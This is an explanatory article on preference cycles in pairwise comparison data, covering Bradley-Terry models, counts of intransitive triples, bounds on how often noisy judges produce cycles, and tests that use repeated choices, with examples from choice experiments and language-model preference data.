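# How random error, attribute comparison and pooled populations produce preference cycles

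## What preference cycles are and the three ways they arise

A preference cycle is a closed chain of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Cycles occur in choice experiments, elections, consumer surveys and people's votes between language model answers. Most people who collect such data want to rank the options, but no ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. How to handle a cycle depends on its cause. It may arise by chance because answers vary randomly, or it may result consistently from the way one person compares options. It may also appear only when someone combines the answers of several people, none of whom has a cyclic preference.

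A preference cycle is made up of pairwise comparisons, each a judgement of which of two options the judge prefers. Pairwise comparisons are popular because people often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Three options make three pairs, and comparing each pair once can produce eight possible results. Six fit a ranking, and the other two are the cycle above and its reverse. Three options in either cycle form an intransitive triple, which older papers call a "circular triad".

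Cyclic preferences are called intransitive because they violate transitivity. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) defines a person, group or society as having transitive preferences if, whenever they prefer x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves that preferences covering every pair contain a cycle exactly when they are not transitive. Its definition of a cycle allows ties and requires only one strict preference, so someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefers C to A, has cyclic preferences.

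If there are no ties, every longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves, so it is enough to look at triples. For example, in a cycle of four, A is preferred to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If C is preferred to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A is preferred to C, then A, C and D do.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, observed that people who face the same two options repeatedly often choose x on some occasions and y on others. He therefore counted x as preferred to y when the person chooses x more than half the time. The data then form a majority table, which shows the share of votes each option received in each pair. The table looks the same whether one person answers many times or many people answer once. It contains a cycle when, for example, majorities choose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

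### Why one score per option cannot hold a cycle

A learner, meaning a statistical or machine-learning system that infers preferences from comparisons, usually gives each option a single score and ranks the options by it. If A's score is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, whatever the votes between A and C were. Tversky pointed out that a scale can reproduce someone's preferences only if those preferences are transitive, and that transitivity is also sufficient when the number of options is finite. More data or a better fitting procedure will not enable single scores to represent a cycle.

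The most common learner of this kind is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives option A a score $s_A$ and option B a score $s_B$, and sets the chance that A wins a comparison between them to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being chosen. A lead of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives the higher-scoring option a two-thirds chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a chance of about 95 per cent. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances.

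One way to derive the formula, which Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) set out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, starts with a judge who has a fixed value for each option. Each time the judge chooses, a random disturbance shifts each value a little, and the judge picks whichever option then has the higher value. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the chances of each choice are exactly those given by the formula. The Bradley-Terry model therefore includes random error and can generate a handful of votes that form a cycle, but the underlying chances cannot form one.

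Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds of A over B are $e^{s_A - s_B}$. The product of the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must be 1, because each score appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A must therefore beat C by four to one. If C instead beats A by two to one, the product is 8 and no scores fit. Dong and colleagues use this same example in logarithms, where the sum round the cycle is 3 log 2 instead of zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero round every cycle of comparisons.

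That condition is much stricter than the absence of a preference cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by two to one, the options can be ranked A, B, C, but the model does not fit exactly because it requires A to beat C by four to one. A poor fit therefore does not prove that there is a cycle.

A learner given a cyclic table will normally still produce scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the standard fitting procedure finds the closest approximation the model allows, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When all pairs have the same number of votes, the resulting order is the order of total wins. In the two-to-one cycle, each option wins half of its comparisons, so all three scores are equal. The model then predicts an even chance on every pair, and nothing in the output shows that there was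 a cycle.

### Nine votes with three possible histories

Suppose that a learner receives nine votes, three on each pair of options, with this result:

| Pair | Votes | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 for A, 1 for B | 2/3 |
| B against C | 2 for B, 1 for C | 2/3 |
| C against A | 2 for C, 1 for A | 2/3 |

All nine votes could have come from a single noisy judge, who has one true ranking but sometimes reports a comparison wrongly. Suppose her ranking is ABC, but she barely cares about the differences, so each of her answers is close to a coin toss. She erred once between A and B, once between B and C, and twice between A and C, which makes four wrong votes out of nine. No other true ranking requires fewer errors, since BCA and CAB also need four and the remaining three need five. Someone with firm preferences would hardly make four errors in nine votes, so the judge has to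 be nearly indifferent.

The second history also involves only one person, but this person follows a threshold rule, deciding on the most important attribute if the options differ enough on it and otherwise on the next one. Tversky's illustration is an employer who cares most about intelligence but ignores small differences in the scores, because they are not quite reliable, and then goes by experience. Suppose A scores 2 on intelligence and 6 on experience, B scores 3 and 4, and C scores 4 and 2, and the employer ignores any gap in intelligence of one point or less. A beats B and B beats C on experience, but C beats A on intelligence because the gap is two points. An employer who applied the rule faultlessly would produce three votes to none on every pair. This one slipped once on each pair, perhaps by misreading a score, which produced the table above.

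In the third case, a cycle arises from pooling different people's votes, even though nobody makes a mistake. Three people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each vote once on every pair. Each person is coherent, meaning that their preferences at a given time fit one ranking without cycles. But two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three rankings to show how a cycle can arise among AI systems when raters with different tastes judge them.

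Vote by vote, the histories compare as follows.

| Votes | Nearly indifferent judge with true ranking ABC | Person with a threshold rule | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for A over B | right | right | from ABC and CAB |
| 1 for B over A | wrong | wrong | from BCA |
| 2 for B over C | right | right | from ABC and BCA |
| 1 for C over B | wrong | wrong | from CAB |
| 2 for C over A | both wrong | right | from BCA and CAB |
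| 1 for A over C | right | wrong | from ABC |
| Wrong votes in all | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The three cases differ in which votes between A and C are errors. The noisy judge chose C over A twice by mistake, and those two errors completed her cycle. The employer's two votes for C followed the rule correctly, and the single vote for A was the mistake. Among the three people, every vote is sincere and correct.

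A learner can't rule out the third history by checking that all the votes came from one person, as an example from Regenwetter and colleagues shows. A student offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places, thirty times for each pair of places. She picks the alumni center (A) over the library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. These are the same shares as in the nine-vote table, and the student begins to doubt that she is rational. But she teaches in a different building on each of her three teaching days, Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and always chooses the place nearest to where she has just taught. Her ranking is therefore ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Her choices are coherent on each day, but the student pooled them across days and mistook them for one fixed preference plus random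 error.

What a learner should conclude depends on where the votes came from. If they came from the nearly indifferent judge, the three options are worth about the same to her and the cycle arose by chance. If they came from the person with the threshold rule, the cycle is a lasting part of how that person chooses, and no ranking will reproduce it. If they came from the three people, each has a clear ranking but they share no common one, so any prediction has to start with who is choosing.

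In a tenth vote, between C and A, the indifferent judge is about as likely to choose one as the other. The employer will probably choose C again. Of the three people, two are sure to choose C and one is sure to choose A. The Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C equal scores, so it predicts an even chance in all these cases. That is about right for the judge, too low for the employer choosing C, and wrong for each of the three people.

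The table alone cannot show which history is true. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved a similar result for votes on a single pair. When votes are anonymous and voters must pick one of the two options, a learner can recover how far opinion leans towards one side, but not whether the disagreement comes from momentary noise, a stable division between people, or ties hidden by the forced choice. Noise should be averaged away, a stable division is a reason to treat people separately, and hidden ties are a reason to ask again or hold back. No procedure can reliably choose between these responses from such votes alone. Their argument considers each pair separately, so it does not address the difference between the noisy judge and the employer, who each look like one slightly inconsistent person on any single pair.

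In practice, most methods that learn from comparisons assume that preference cycles come from random error. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) criticizes this assumption in two large uses of comparison data. One is LM Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The other is the training of reward models, which score a language model's answers while it is being tuned to human preferences. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry model in either setting treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, find the same assumption in studies of language models' own choices.

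In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of methods for training language models on preferences, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) list two ways real data break the Bradley-Terry assumptions: different attributes can dominate different comparisons, and different annotators can want different things. Chawla and colleagues name both and add correlated noise, where the disturbances to different options are not independent.

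## How often a noisy but transitive judge produces cycles

Anyone who blames a cycle on random error assumes that a noisy but transitive judge would produce about as many cycles as the data contain. Checking this requires a way to count cycles and an estimate of how many such a judge would produce.

### Counting intransitive triples

Five options form ten triples, few enough to inspect one by one, but a hundred options form 161,700. If the judge has compared every pair once and there are no ties, the number of wins each option has is enough to find the count. *The maximum number of strongly connected subtournaments* (1965) gives the reason. In a triple that fits a ranking, exactly one option beats the other two, and in an intransitive triple none does. An option with $w$ wins beats both others in as many triples as there are pairs among the options it defeated, which is $w(w-1)/2$. Adding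 these numbers over all $n$ options gives the number of transitive triples, and the remaining triples are intransitive:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{w_i}{2}$$

*Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads* (Harris and McShane, 2024) traces such counts to the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith, who used them in 1940 to analyse comparison data.

Suppose a judge's true ranking is ABCDE, and she gets nine of the ten comparisons right but puts E over A.

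| Option | Beats | Wins ($w$) | $w(w-1)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 |

Seven of the ten triples are transitive, and the other three, ABE, ACE and ADE, are intransitive. A single wrong answer caused all three. If her only mistake had been to put B over A, the wins would have been 3, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and there would have been no cycle. In general, one error between options that are $k$ places apart in the true ranking creates $k-1$ intransitive triples. The number of intransitive triples therefore depends on where the errors fall as well as on how many there are.

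Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistency by dividing it by the largest count possible:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \begin{cases} (n^3 - n)/24 & n \text{ odd} \\ (n^3 - 4n)/24 & n \text{ even} \end{cases}$$

The coefficient is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. With five options the maximum is five intransitive triples, which occurs when every option wins twice. The judge above has a coefficient of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

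That is a low score for someone who got nine answers out of ten right. A judge who tossed a coin for every answer would make a quarter of the triples intransitive on average, or 2.5 out of ten, which gives an average coefficient of 0.5. This average is $3/(n+1)$ for odd $n$ and $3/(n+2)$ for even $n$, so it falls to 0.375 with six options and 0.14 with twenty. Comparing coefficients from sets of different sizes is therefore misleading. The share of intransitive triples is easier to compare, because random answers always give an average of a quarter.

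Kendall and Babington Smith's example was a dog choosing between six foods. The University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces the dog's choices, which contain five intransitive triples of a possible eight. The resulting coefficient of 0.375 is exactly the average that coin flips would produce with six options, though the page describes it as moderate consistency. Four of the five triples include the same choice, apple over meat. If the dog had chosen meat over apple, only one intransitive triple would remain and the coefficient would be 0.875.

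The win-count formula does not allow ties. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the coefficient to data with ties.

### When some pairs are missing

Judges rarely vote on every pair in a large set of options. Biologists who study dominance in animal groups often face the same problem, because they never see many of the pairs interact. One early suggestion was to score each unknown relationship as half a win for each animal. De Vries (1995), in *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies*, showed that this systematically underestimates how linear the hierarchy is.

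Filling in missing answers at random has a similar effect. Suppose the judge with the ranking ABCDE answers nine comparisons correctly, but nobody asks her to compare A and E. If an analyst tosses a coin for the missing answer, the coefficient is 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, so it averages 0.7 even though she made no mistakes.

The simplest remedy is to count only complete triples, those in which all three pairs have a result. Shizuka and McDonald (2012), in *A social network perspective on measurements of dominance hierarchies*, recommend this measure because it doesn't require filling in missing results and its expected value under random outcomes is the same for groups of every size. Using 101 published dominance tables, they showed that the older methods underestimate order, especially in larger groups, which tend to have more missing pairs. The judge who was never asked about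 A and E has seven complete triples, and none is intransitive.

Counting only complete triples discards any information in the incomplete ones, as Shizuka and McDonald (2015) acknowledge in *The network motif architecture of dominance hierarchies*. They compared each of 172 animal groups with 1,000 simulated groups in which the same pairs had interacted but the winner of each pair was random. In 99 per cent of the animal groups, intransitive triples were rarer than in the simulations. A similar baseline suits votes because it includes only the pairs that people actually compared.

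Missing pairs can also hide longer cycles, because these then need not include an intransitive triple. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and nobody asks her about A and C or about B and D, her preferences form a cycle of four, but no three options have all their pairs compared. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) gives an example with a cycle of six in which every complete triple is consistent. If the experimenter picks pairs at random, avoiding this problem generally takes at least on the order of $n^{3/2}$ pairs for $n$ options, according to *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* (2015). For 100 options, $n^{3/2}$ is 1,000, out of 4,950 possible pairs, but the result doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

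Another approach is to look at cycles of every length. *Inconsistency indices for incomplete pairwise comparisons matrices* (2019) does this for judges who state how strongly they prefer one option to another. One of its indices is the inconsistency of the worst cycle. When $n-1$ comparisons link all $n$ options, there are no cycles, so this index is zero by definition and is not evidence that the judge is consistent.

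### The expected rate when every comparison is equally reliable

Take three options with the true ranking ABC and a judge who gets each comparison right with probability $p$, independently of the others. She votes once on each pair. To produce the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, she must be right twice and then wrong, which has probability $p^2(1-p)$. The reverse cycle requires two errors and one correct answer, A over C, and has probability $p(1-p)^2$. Together they give

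$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time makes 9 per cent of triples intransitive. The share is 21 per cent for a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time and 25 per cent for one who chooses at random. When errors are rare, the share of intransitive triples is almost the same as the error rate. For example, a judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time makes 0.99 per cent of triples intransitive.

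Most triples that contain an error are still transitive. At $p = 0.9$ the judge makes at least one mistake in 27 per cent of triples, but only 9 per cent of triples are intransitive. The other 18 per cent fit a ranking that isn't her true one, so a low rate of cycles doesn't guarantee that the ranking inferred from her choices is right.

The same rate applies to larger sets. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives the expected number of intransitive triples among $n$ options as $\binom{n}{3}p(1-p)$. Twenty options form 1,140 triples, so a judge who is right nine times out of ten should produce about 103 intransitive ones. Random error at that rate is enough to explain a hundred cycles among twenty options, so that many cycles is not strong evidence against transitive preferences.

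These figures assume one vote per pair. If the judge votes several times on each pair and the majority decides, errors become less likely and cycles become rarer.

### The expected rate under Bradley-Terry

With a constant $p$, a judge is as likely to confuse the best option with the worst as with the second best. The Bradley-Terry model is usually more realistic, since errors become less likely as the gap in scores grows. Because its odds multiply to 1 round any cycle, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, and the chance that a triple is intransitive is

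$$2 \, P(A \text{ over } B) \, P(B \text{ over } C) \, P(C \text{ over } A)$$

The table applies this formula to three options with equally spaced scores. The last column shows the rate for a judge who is as accurate on A and C as on the neighbouring pairs.

| Gap between neighbouring scores | Right on neighbours | Right on A and C | Intransitive triples | With constant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
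| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 24% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

At a gap of 3, the cycle rates under the two assumptions differ by a factor of ten, although accuracy on neighbouring options is the same. A single error produces a cycle only if the judge picks C over A, which is the error Bradley-Terry makes least likely. Under Bradley-Terry, the judge gets neighbouring options wrong about once in 21 comparisons, but A and C only about once in 400.

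The expected rate of cycles therefore depends on how the scores are spaced and can't be predicted from a judge's average accuracy alone. In one of Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's examples, the options' strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an option of strength $x$ beats one of strength $y$ with probability $x/(x+y)$. This is a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are the logarithms of the strengths. About 17 per cent of triples in this example are intransitive.

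The choice of pairs also affects how often cycles appear. Many learning algorithms reduce the number of comparisons they need by using mostly pairs whose scores seem close, because those answers carry the most information. The complete triples they collect will have smaller score gaps than triples picked at random, so a higher share will be intransitive even if the judge is no noisier than anyone else.

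### Why the rate normally stays below 25 per cent

Neither model gives a rate above 25 per cent. The same limit holds for any judge who satisfies one fairly mild condition. Let $x$ be the chance that she puts A over B, $y$ the chance that she puts B over C and $z$ the chance that she puts A over C, and suppose that $x$ and $y$ are at least one half. The condition is that $z$ is at least as large as the smaller of $x$ and $y$. In other words, A beats C at least as reliably as the weaker of the other two pairs. If her errors are independent, the chance of a cycle is

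$$R = xy(1-z) + (1-x)(1-y)z$$

An increase in $z$ changes $R$ at the rate $1 - x - y$, which is never positive. The chance of a cycle is therefore greatest when $z$ is as small as the condition allows. Call the smaller of the two neighbouring probabilities $m$ and the larger $M$, and set $z = m$:

$$R \le mM(1-m) + (1-m)(1-M)m = m(1-m) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

A judge with constant accuracy $m$ produces cycles at the rate given by the middle expression, so she is the worst case. A judge who is right at least 90 per cent of the time on both neighbouring pairs, and no less accurate on A and C than on the neighbouring pair she judges less accurately, produces cycles in at most 9 per cent of triples. A judge who tosses a coin on every pair reaches the limit of 25 per cent, and so does one who always puts B over C but tosses a coin whenever A is involved.

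Choice probabilities that satisfy this condition are moderately transitive. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies models in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in their utility divided by a measure of how different the options are. That measure has to behave like a distance, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The utility difference between A and C equals the sum of the other two differences, so the ratio for A and C can't be smaller than both of the other ratios. The paper proves that moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of these models, which include many standard ones, such as nested logit, covariance probit and elimination by aspects.

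Without moderate transitivity the rate can be higher. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Suppose a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, but tosses a coin between A and C. She satisfies the weak condition, and half of her triples are intransitive. This is the highest rate the condition allows, because $R$ is largest when $z$ is at its minimum of one half, where it equals half of $xy + (1-x)(1-y)$. That sum is the chance of being right on both neighbouring pairs or wrong on both, so it is at most 1.

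A judge like this is possible if two options are much harder to compare with each other than either is with a third. Anyone using the 25 per cent limit needs to consider whether the options include such a pair. Morrison's *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices* examines 42 models that represent each option by a spread of possible values along one dimension. It finds stochastic transitivity vulnerable in most of them and suggests discarding the weak version.

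### Judges whose values or rankings change between answers

Choices can also vary randomly because the judge has no single true ranking. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) analyses two such cases. In the first, each option has a range of possible values. Whenever the judge compares two options, she draws a new value for each and picks the higher one. These draws resemble the random disturbances behind the Bradley-Terry model, except that their spread can differ between options.

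Rubinstein and Segal prove that such a judge produces a cycle with probability at most 8/27, or about 30 per cent. Their example reaches the limit with these values:

- A is worth 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3.
- B is worth 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3.
- C is always worth 2.

A beats B with probability 5/9, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. The chance of this cycle is 20/81 and the chance of its reverse is 4/81, for a total of 8/27, or about 30 per cent. The total exceeds 25 per cent because the underlying probabilities form a cycle, as they do for nontransitive dice. More votes on each pair would make this cycle clearer instead of removing it.

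In the second case, the judge draws a complete ranking at random before each comparison and answers according to it. The probability of a cycle is then at most one third. Any ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements A over B, B over C and C over A, so the probabilities of the three statements add up to a number $S$ between 1 and 2. The probability of a cycle is at most $(S/3)^3 + (1 - S/3)^3$, because a product of three nonnegative numbers with a fixed sum is greatest when they are equal. This bound is largest when $S$ is 1 or 2, where it equals 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3.

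A judge reaches this limit only by drawing the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability, or by drawing their three reversals with equal probability. The adviser with three meeting places draws from the first set, so her student would have found a cycle a third of the time if he had asked about each pair once, on days chosen at random. The limit also applies to a population of people who each have transitive preferences, if a different, randomly chosen person judges each pair.

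A judge who remembers her recent valuations produces fewer cycles. Rubinstein and Segal consider a judge who compares A with B, then B with C, then C with A, and remembers the values she drew in the previous comparison but not those from two comparisons ago. She uses the same values for B and C in both of their comparisons, but draws a new value for A at the end. She can produce cycles in at most 25 per cent of triples. If all three options have the same uniform range of values, she produces them in 1/12 of triples, or about 8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for someone who remembers nothing. An experimenter who asks about a triple in quick succession may therefore see fewer cycles than one who spreads the questions out, even if the judge's tastes vary just as much.

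Rubinstein and Segal conclude that a low number of cycles does not prove that someone has transitive preferences and makes occasional mistakes. Most of a judge's triples can be transitive even if she consults no fixed preference.

The limits for the different kinds of judge are:

| Judge | Highest chance that a triple is intransitive |
|---|---|
| Moderately transitive, with independent errors | 25% |
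| Draws fresh values, remembers the latest ones | 25% |
| Draws fresh values for every comparison | 30% |
| Draws a fresh ranking for every comparison | 33% |
| Weakly transitive only, with independent errors | 50% |

A threshold rule has no such limit, since someone who applies it without slips can produce the same cycle every time.

These limits are most useful for separate triples or small sets. In a complete table with many options, the share of intransitive triples can't go far above 25 per cent, whatever the judge does. The maximum is 50 per cent for five options, 36 per cent for nine and 29 per cent for 21, and it keeps falling towards 25 as options are added. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe an extreme case with three groups of options called rock, paper and scissors. Each group always beats one of the others and always loses to the third, while options in the same group are evenly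 matched. The expected share of intransitive triples is exactly 25 per cent, the same as if a coin toss decided every comparison, even though most of the outcomes are predictable.

### How soon a table without any cycles becomes unlikely

With more than a few options, even careful judges rarely produce a complete table of pairwise choices without a cycle, so it is unreasonable to treat a single cycle as a sign that something is wrong with a judge. A table for $n$ options has no cycles only if it matches one of the $n!$ possible rankings. A judge who decides each pair by tossing a fair coin is equally likely to produce any table, so her chance of avoiding cycles is $n!$ divided by $2^{n(n-1)/2}$.

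For a judge with constant accuracy $p$, a ranking that differs from the true one on $d$ pairs requires $d$ errors and correct answers everywhere else. Adding the probabilities of all the rankings gives

$$P(\text{no cycle}) = p^{\,n(n-1)/2} \prod_{k=1}^{n} \left(1 + q + \dots + q^{k-1}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The product comes from building a ranking by adding options one at a time in their true order. The $k$th option can move ahead of any number of the $k-1$ options already in place, from none to all, and each option it passes adds one error.

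| Options | Coin | Right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 79% | 91% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 46% | 75% |
| 5 | 12% | 19% | 55% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 86,000 | 1 in 40 |

Even a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time has only about one chance in 50 million of comparing every pair of 20 options without producing a cycle. Rubinstein and Segal note that if the judge decides by coin toss, the probability that one cycle runs through every option approaches certainty as the number of options grows.

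Keeping only the judges whose tables have no cycles would make judges look much more accurate than they are. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) shows how strongly this would distort a large data set. Noisy tables without cycles follow a different distribution, the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it reverses. In those tables, the option at one end of the true ranking keeps its place with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the number of options, $n$, grows. Among all noisy tables, the chance that this option has the most extreme number of wins falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

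### How precisely data can measure consistency

An observed coefficient is subject to chance, since another set of votes would have given a different number. Until recently the theory covered mainly the coin-tossing judge, but Chatterjee and Bhattacharya provide confidence intervals for a much wider range of judges. They treat the options as a random sample from a larger population and assume that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the kinds of options being compared. The population coefficient is 1 minus four times the expected share of intransitive triples. For a judge with constant accuracy $p$ it is $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which is 0.64 at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.16 at 70 per cent.

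The size of the chance variation depends on the unknown pattern of preferences. If some options tend to appear in more cycles than others, the error in the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of options, $n$, grows. If all options tend to appear equally often, the error shrinks as $1/n$ and may not follow a bell curve. For a judge who decides by coin toss, it shrinks faster still, as $1/n^{3/2}$.

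The procedure first tests whether cycles are spread evenly across the options. If they are not, it uses a standard interval based on the normal distribution. If they are, it tests whether the votes look like coin tosses by counting how many sets of four options fit a ranking. If the votes look like coin tosses, it calculates the interval from the known formula for coin tosses. Otherwise, it simulates the chance variation from the observed table.

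Chatterjee and Bhattacharya tested the method on four simulated patterns, with 1,000 options and 100 intervals for each. The intervals were meant to contain the true coefficient 95 per cent of the time. They did so 93 per cent of the time for the Bradley-Terry example and for a judge with 70 per cent accuracy, and 98 per cent of the time for a coin and for a pattern in which every pair has a fixed outcome. These results support the method for very large tables, but a complete table of 1,000 options takes 499,500 comparisons. At that size, their formula for the 70 per cent judge gives a margin of about 0.0025 either side of 0.16. For 20 options, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.12, so a small experiment can't estimate the coefficient precisely even if the approximation still holds.

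The pattern with fixed outcomes is effectively a threshold rule. The options lie on a line from 0 to 1. The lower of two options wins if they are less than 0.8 apart, and otherwise the higher one wins. An employer would choose this way if the candidates' intelligence rose along the line while their experience fell, and he ignored any difference in intelligence smaller than 0.8. He makes no errors, but his coefficient is 0.648 and 8.8 per cent of his triples are intransitive. A noisy judge who is right 90 per cent of the time has nearly the same figures, with a coefficient of 0.64 and an expected rate of 9 per cent.

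## Testing whether random error can account for the cycles observed

The employer and the noisy judge in the last example produce about the same number of cycles, but repeating the questions would distinguish them. If asked twice about all 190 pairs of the 20 options, the employer would give the same answers both times, while the judge would change her answer on about 34 pairs. Random error can therefore explain the judge's cycles but not the employer's.

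To test whether random error explains a set of cycles, an analyst first uses repeated votes to estimate how often the judge errs. The analyst then calculates how many cycles a judge with a true ranking and that error rate would produce, and compares the result with the number in the data.

### Estimating the error rate

Suppose a judge errs on a pair with probability $e$ and answers the same question twice. Her two answers differ if she is right and then wrong, or wrong and then right, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. This probability is the same whichever option she really prefers, so the analyst can estimate $e$ without knowing her true ranking. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, used this method with people choosing between gambles. Participants reversed about 13 per cent of their choices, which implies an error rate of 7 per cent.

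If the error rate is the same on every pair, the expected share of intransitive triples is $e(1-e)$, exactly half the reversal rate. With a reversal rate of 13 per cent, we would therefore expect cycles in 6.5 per cent of triples. The same ratio holds when some judges are more careful than others, because each judge's expected cycle rate is half her own reversal rate.

The repeated votes must come from the same person, because two people who disagree may want different things, as the three coherent people in the nine-vote table do.

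Estimating error from how badly a ranking or a set of scores fits the votes is also risky, because any real cycle then counts as error. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three equal scores, which amounts to treating every vote as a coin toss. Coin tosses produce cycles so often that the real one no longer looks unusual. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures intransitivity as the distance from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) makes a similar criticism of that approach.

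### Why coin tosses are the wrong comparison

Suppose a judge compares 20 options, reverses 18 per cent of her answers when asked again, and has 200 intransitive triples out of 1,140. Her reversals imply an error rate of 10 per cent. A noisy judge with that error rate on every pair would produce only about 103 intransitive triples, with a standard deviation of about 26, so her 200 is almost four standard deviations too high for random error of this kind. An analyst who instead compares her with someone tossing a coin for every answer will conclude that she is remarkably consistent, because the coin would produce about 285 intransitive triples, with a standard deviation of about 15.

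Almost any judge with real preferences will produce fewer cycles than coin flips would, including a judge who follows a threshold rule. The employer who never errs still has cycles in 8.8 per cent of his triples, about a third of the coin-flip rate, and none of these cycles come from error.

The standard deviation of 26 takes into account that triples share pairs, so one wrong answer can make as many as 18 triples intransitive. If the triples were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 10, and 130 cycles would wrongly look unusual. Simulation avoids this mistake. Using the same pairs and number of votes as in the data, the analyst starts with a ranking, reverses each answer with the estimated error probability, and counts the cycles. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the count varies by chance. Chawla and colleagues ran 1,000 such simulations for each set of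 language model choices they tested.

Some researchers have made the opposite comparison and rejected transitivity only if cycles were more common than coin tosses would produce. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, point out that people who chose by tossing coins would pass this test. The test also becomes easier to pass as options are added. With five options, 88 per cent of the possible sets of coin-toss choices contain a cycle, so a group in which 80 per cent of people have cyclic choices would count as transitive.

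They also object that the same reasoning can support two incompatible conclusions. With three options, choosing by coin flip produces cycles 25 per cent of the time and any particular ranking 12.5 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of people give cyclic answers and 30 per cent rank the options ABC, both patterns are more common than they would be by chance, but people can't all be intransitive and all have the ranking ABC.

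### A worked case with gambles

Birnbaum and Schmidt's main experiment had 127 students choose between three options: a 50 per cent chance of $100 (A), a 90 per cent chance of $50 (B) and a sure $37 (C). Two theories of choice under risk predicted that people could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The students made each choice twice in a session, with the positions of the two options swapped the second time.

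In the first session, 24 students reversed their choice between A and B, 25 between B and C, and only nine between A and C. These reversals imply error rates of 11, 11 and 4 per cent. Given these rates and Birnbaum and Schmidt's estimates of how many students held each ranking, about ten students would be expected to produce a cycle by mistake in each round of three choices. Nine students produced one in the first round and eight in the second. Only two students repeated the same cycle, and error alone would lead about one to do so.

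Birnbaum and Schmidt also fitted two models to the full set of answers, one that allowed some students to have truly cyclic preferences and one that did not. Across nine tests, which covered two similar sets of gambles and a second group of people recruited online, allowing cyclic preferences never significantly improved the fit. The test was fairly sensitive, since it would have rejected the model without cyclic preferences if three more students had repeated the predicted cycle. Random error is therefore enough to explain the cycles in this experiment, although other gambles might still produce real ones.

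### What happens with more votes per pair

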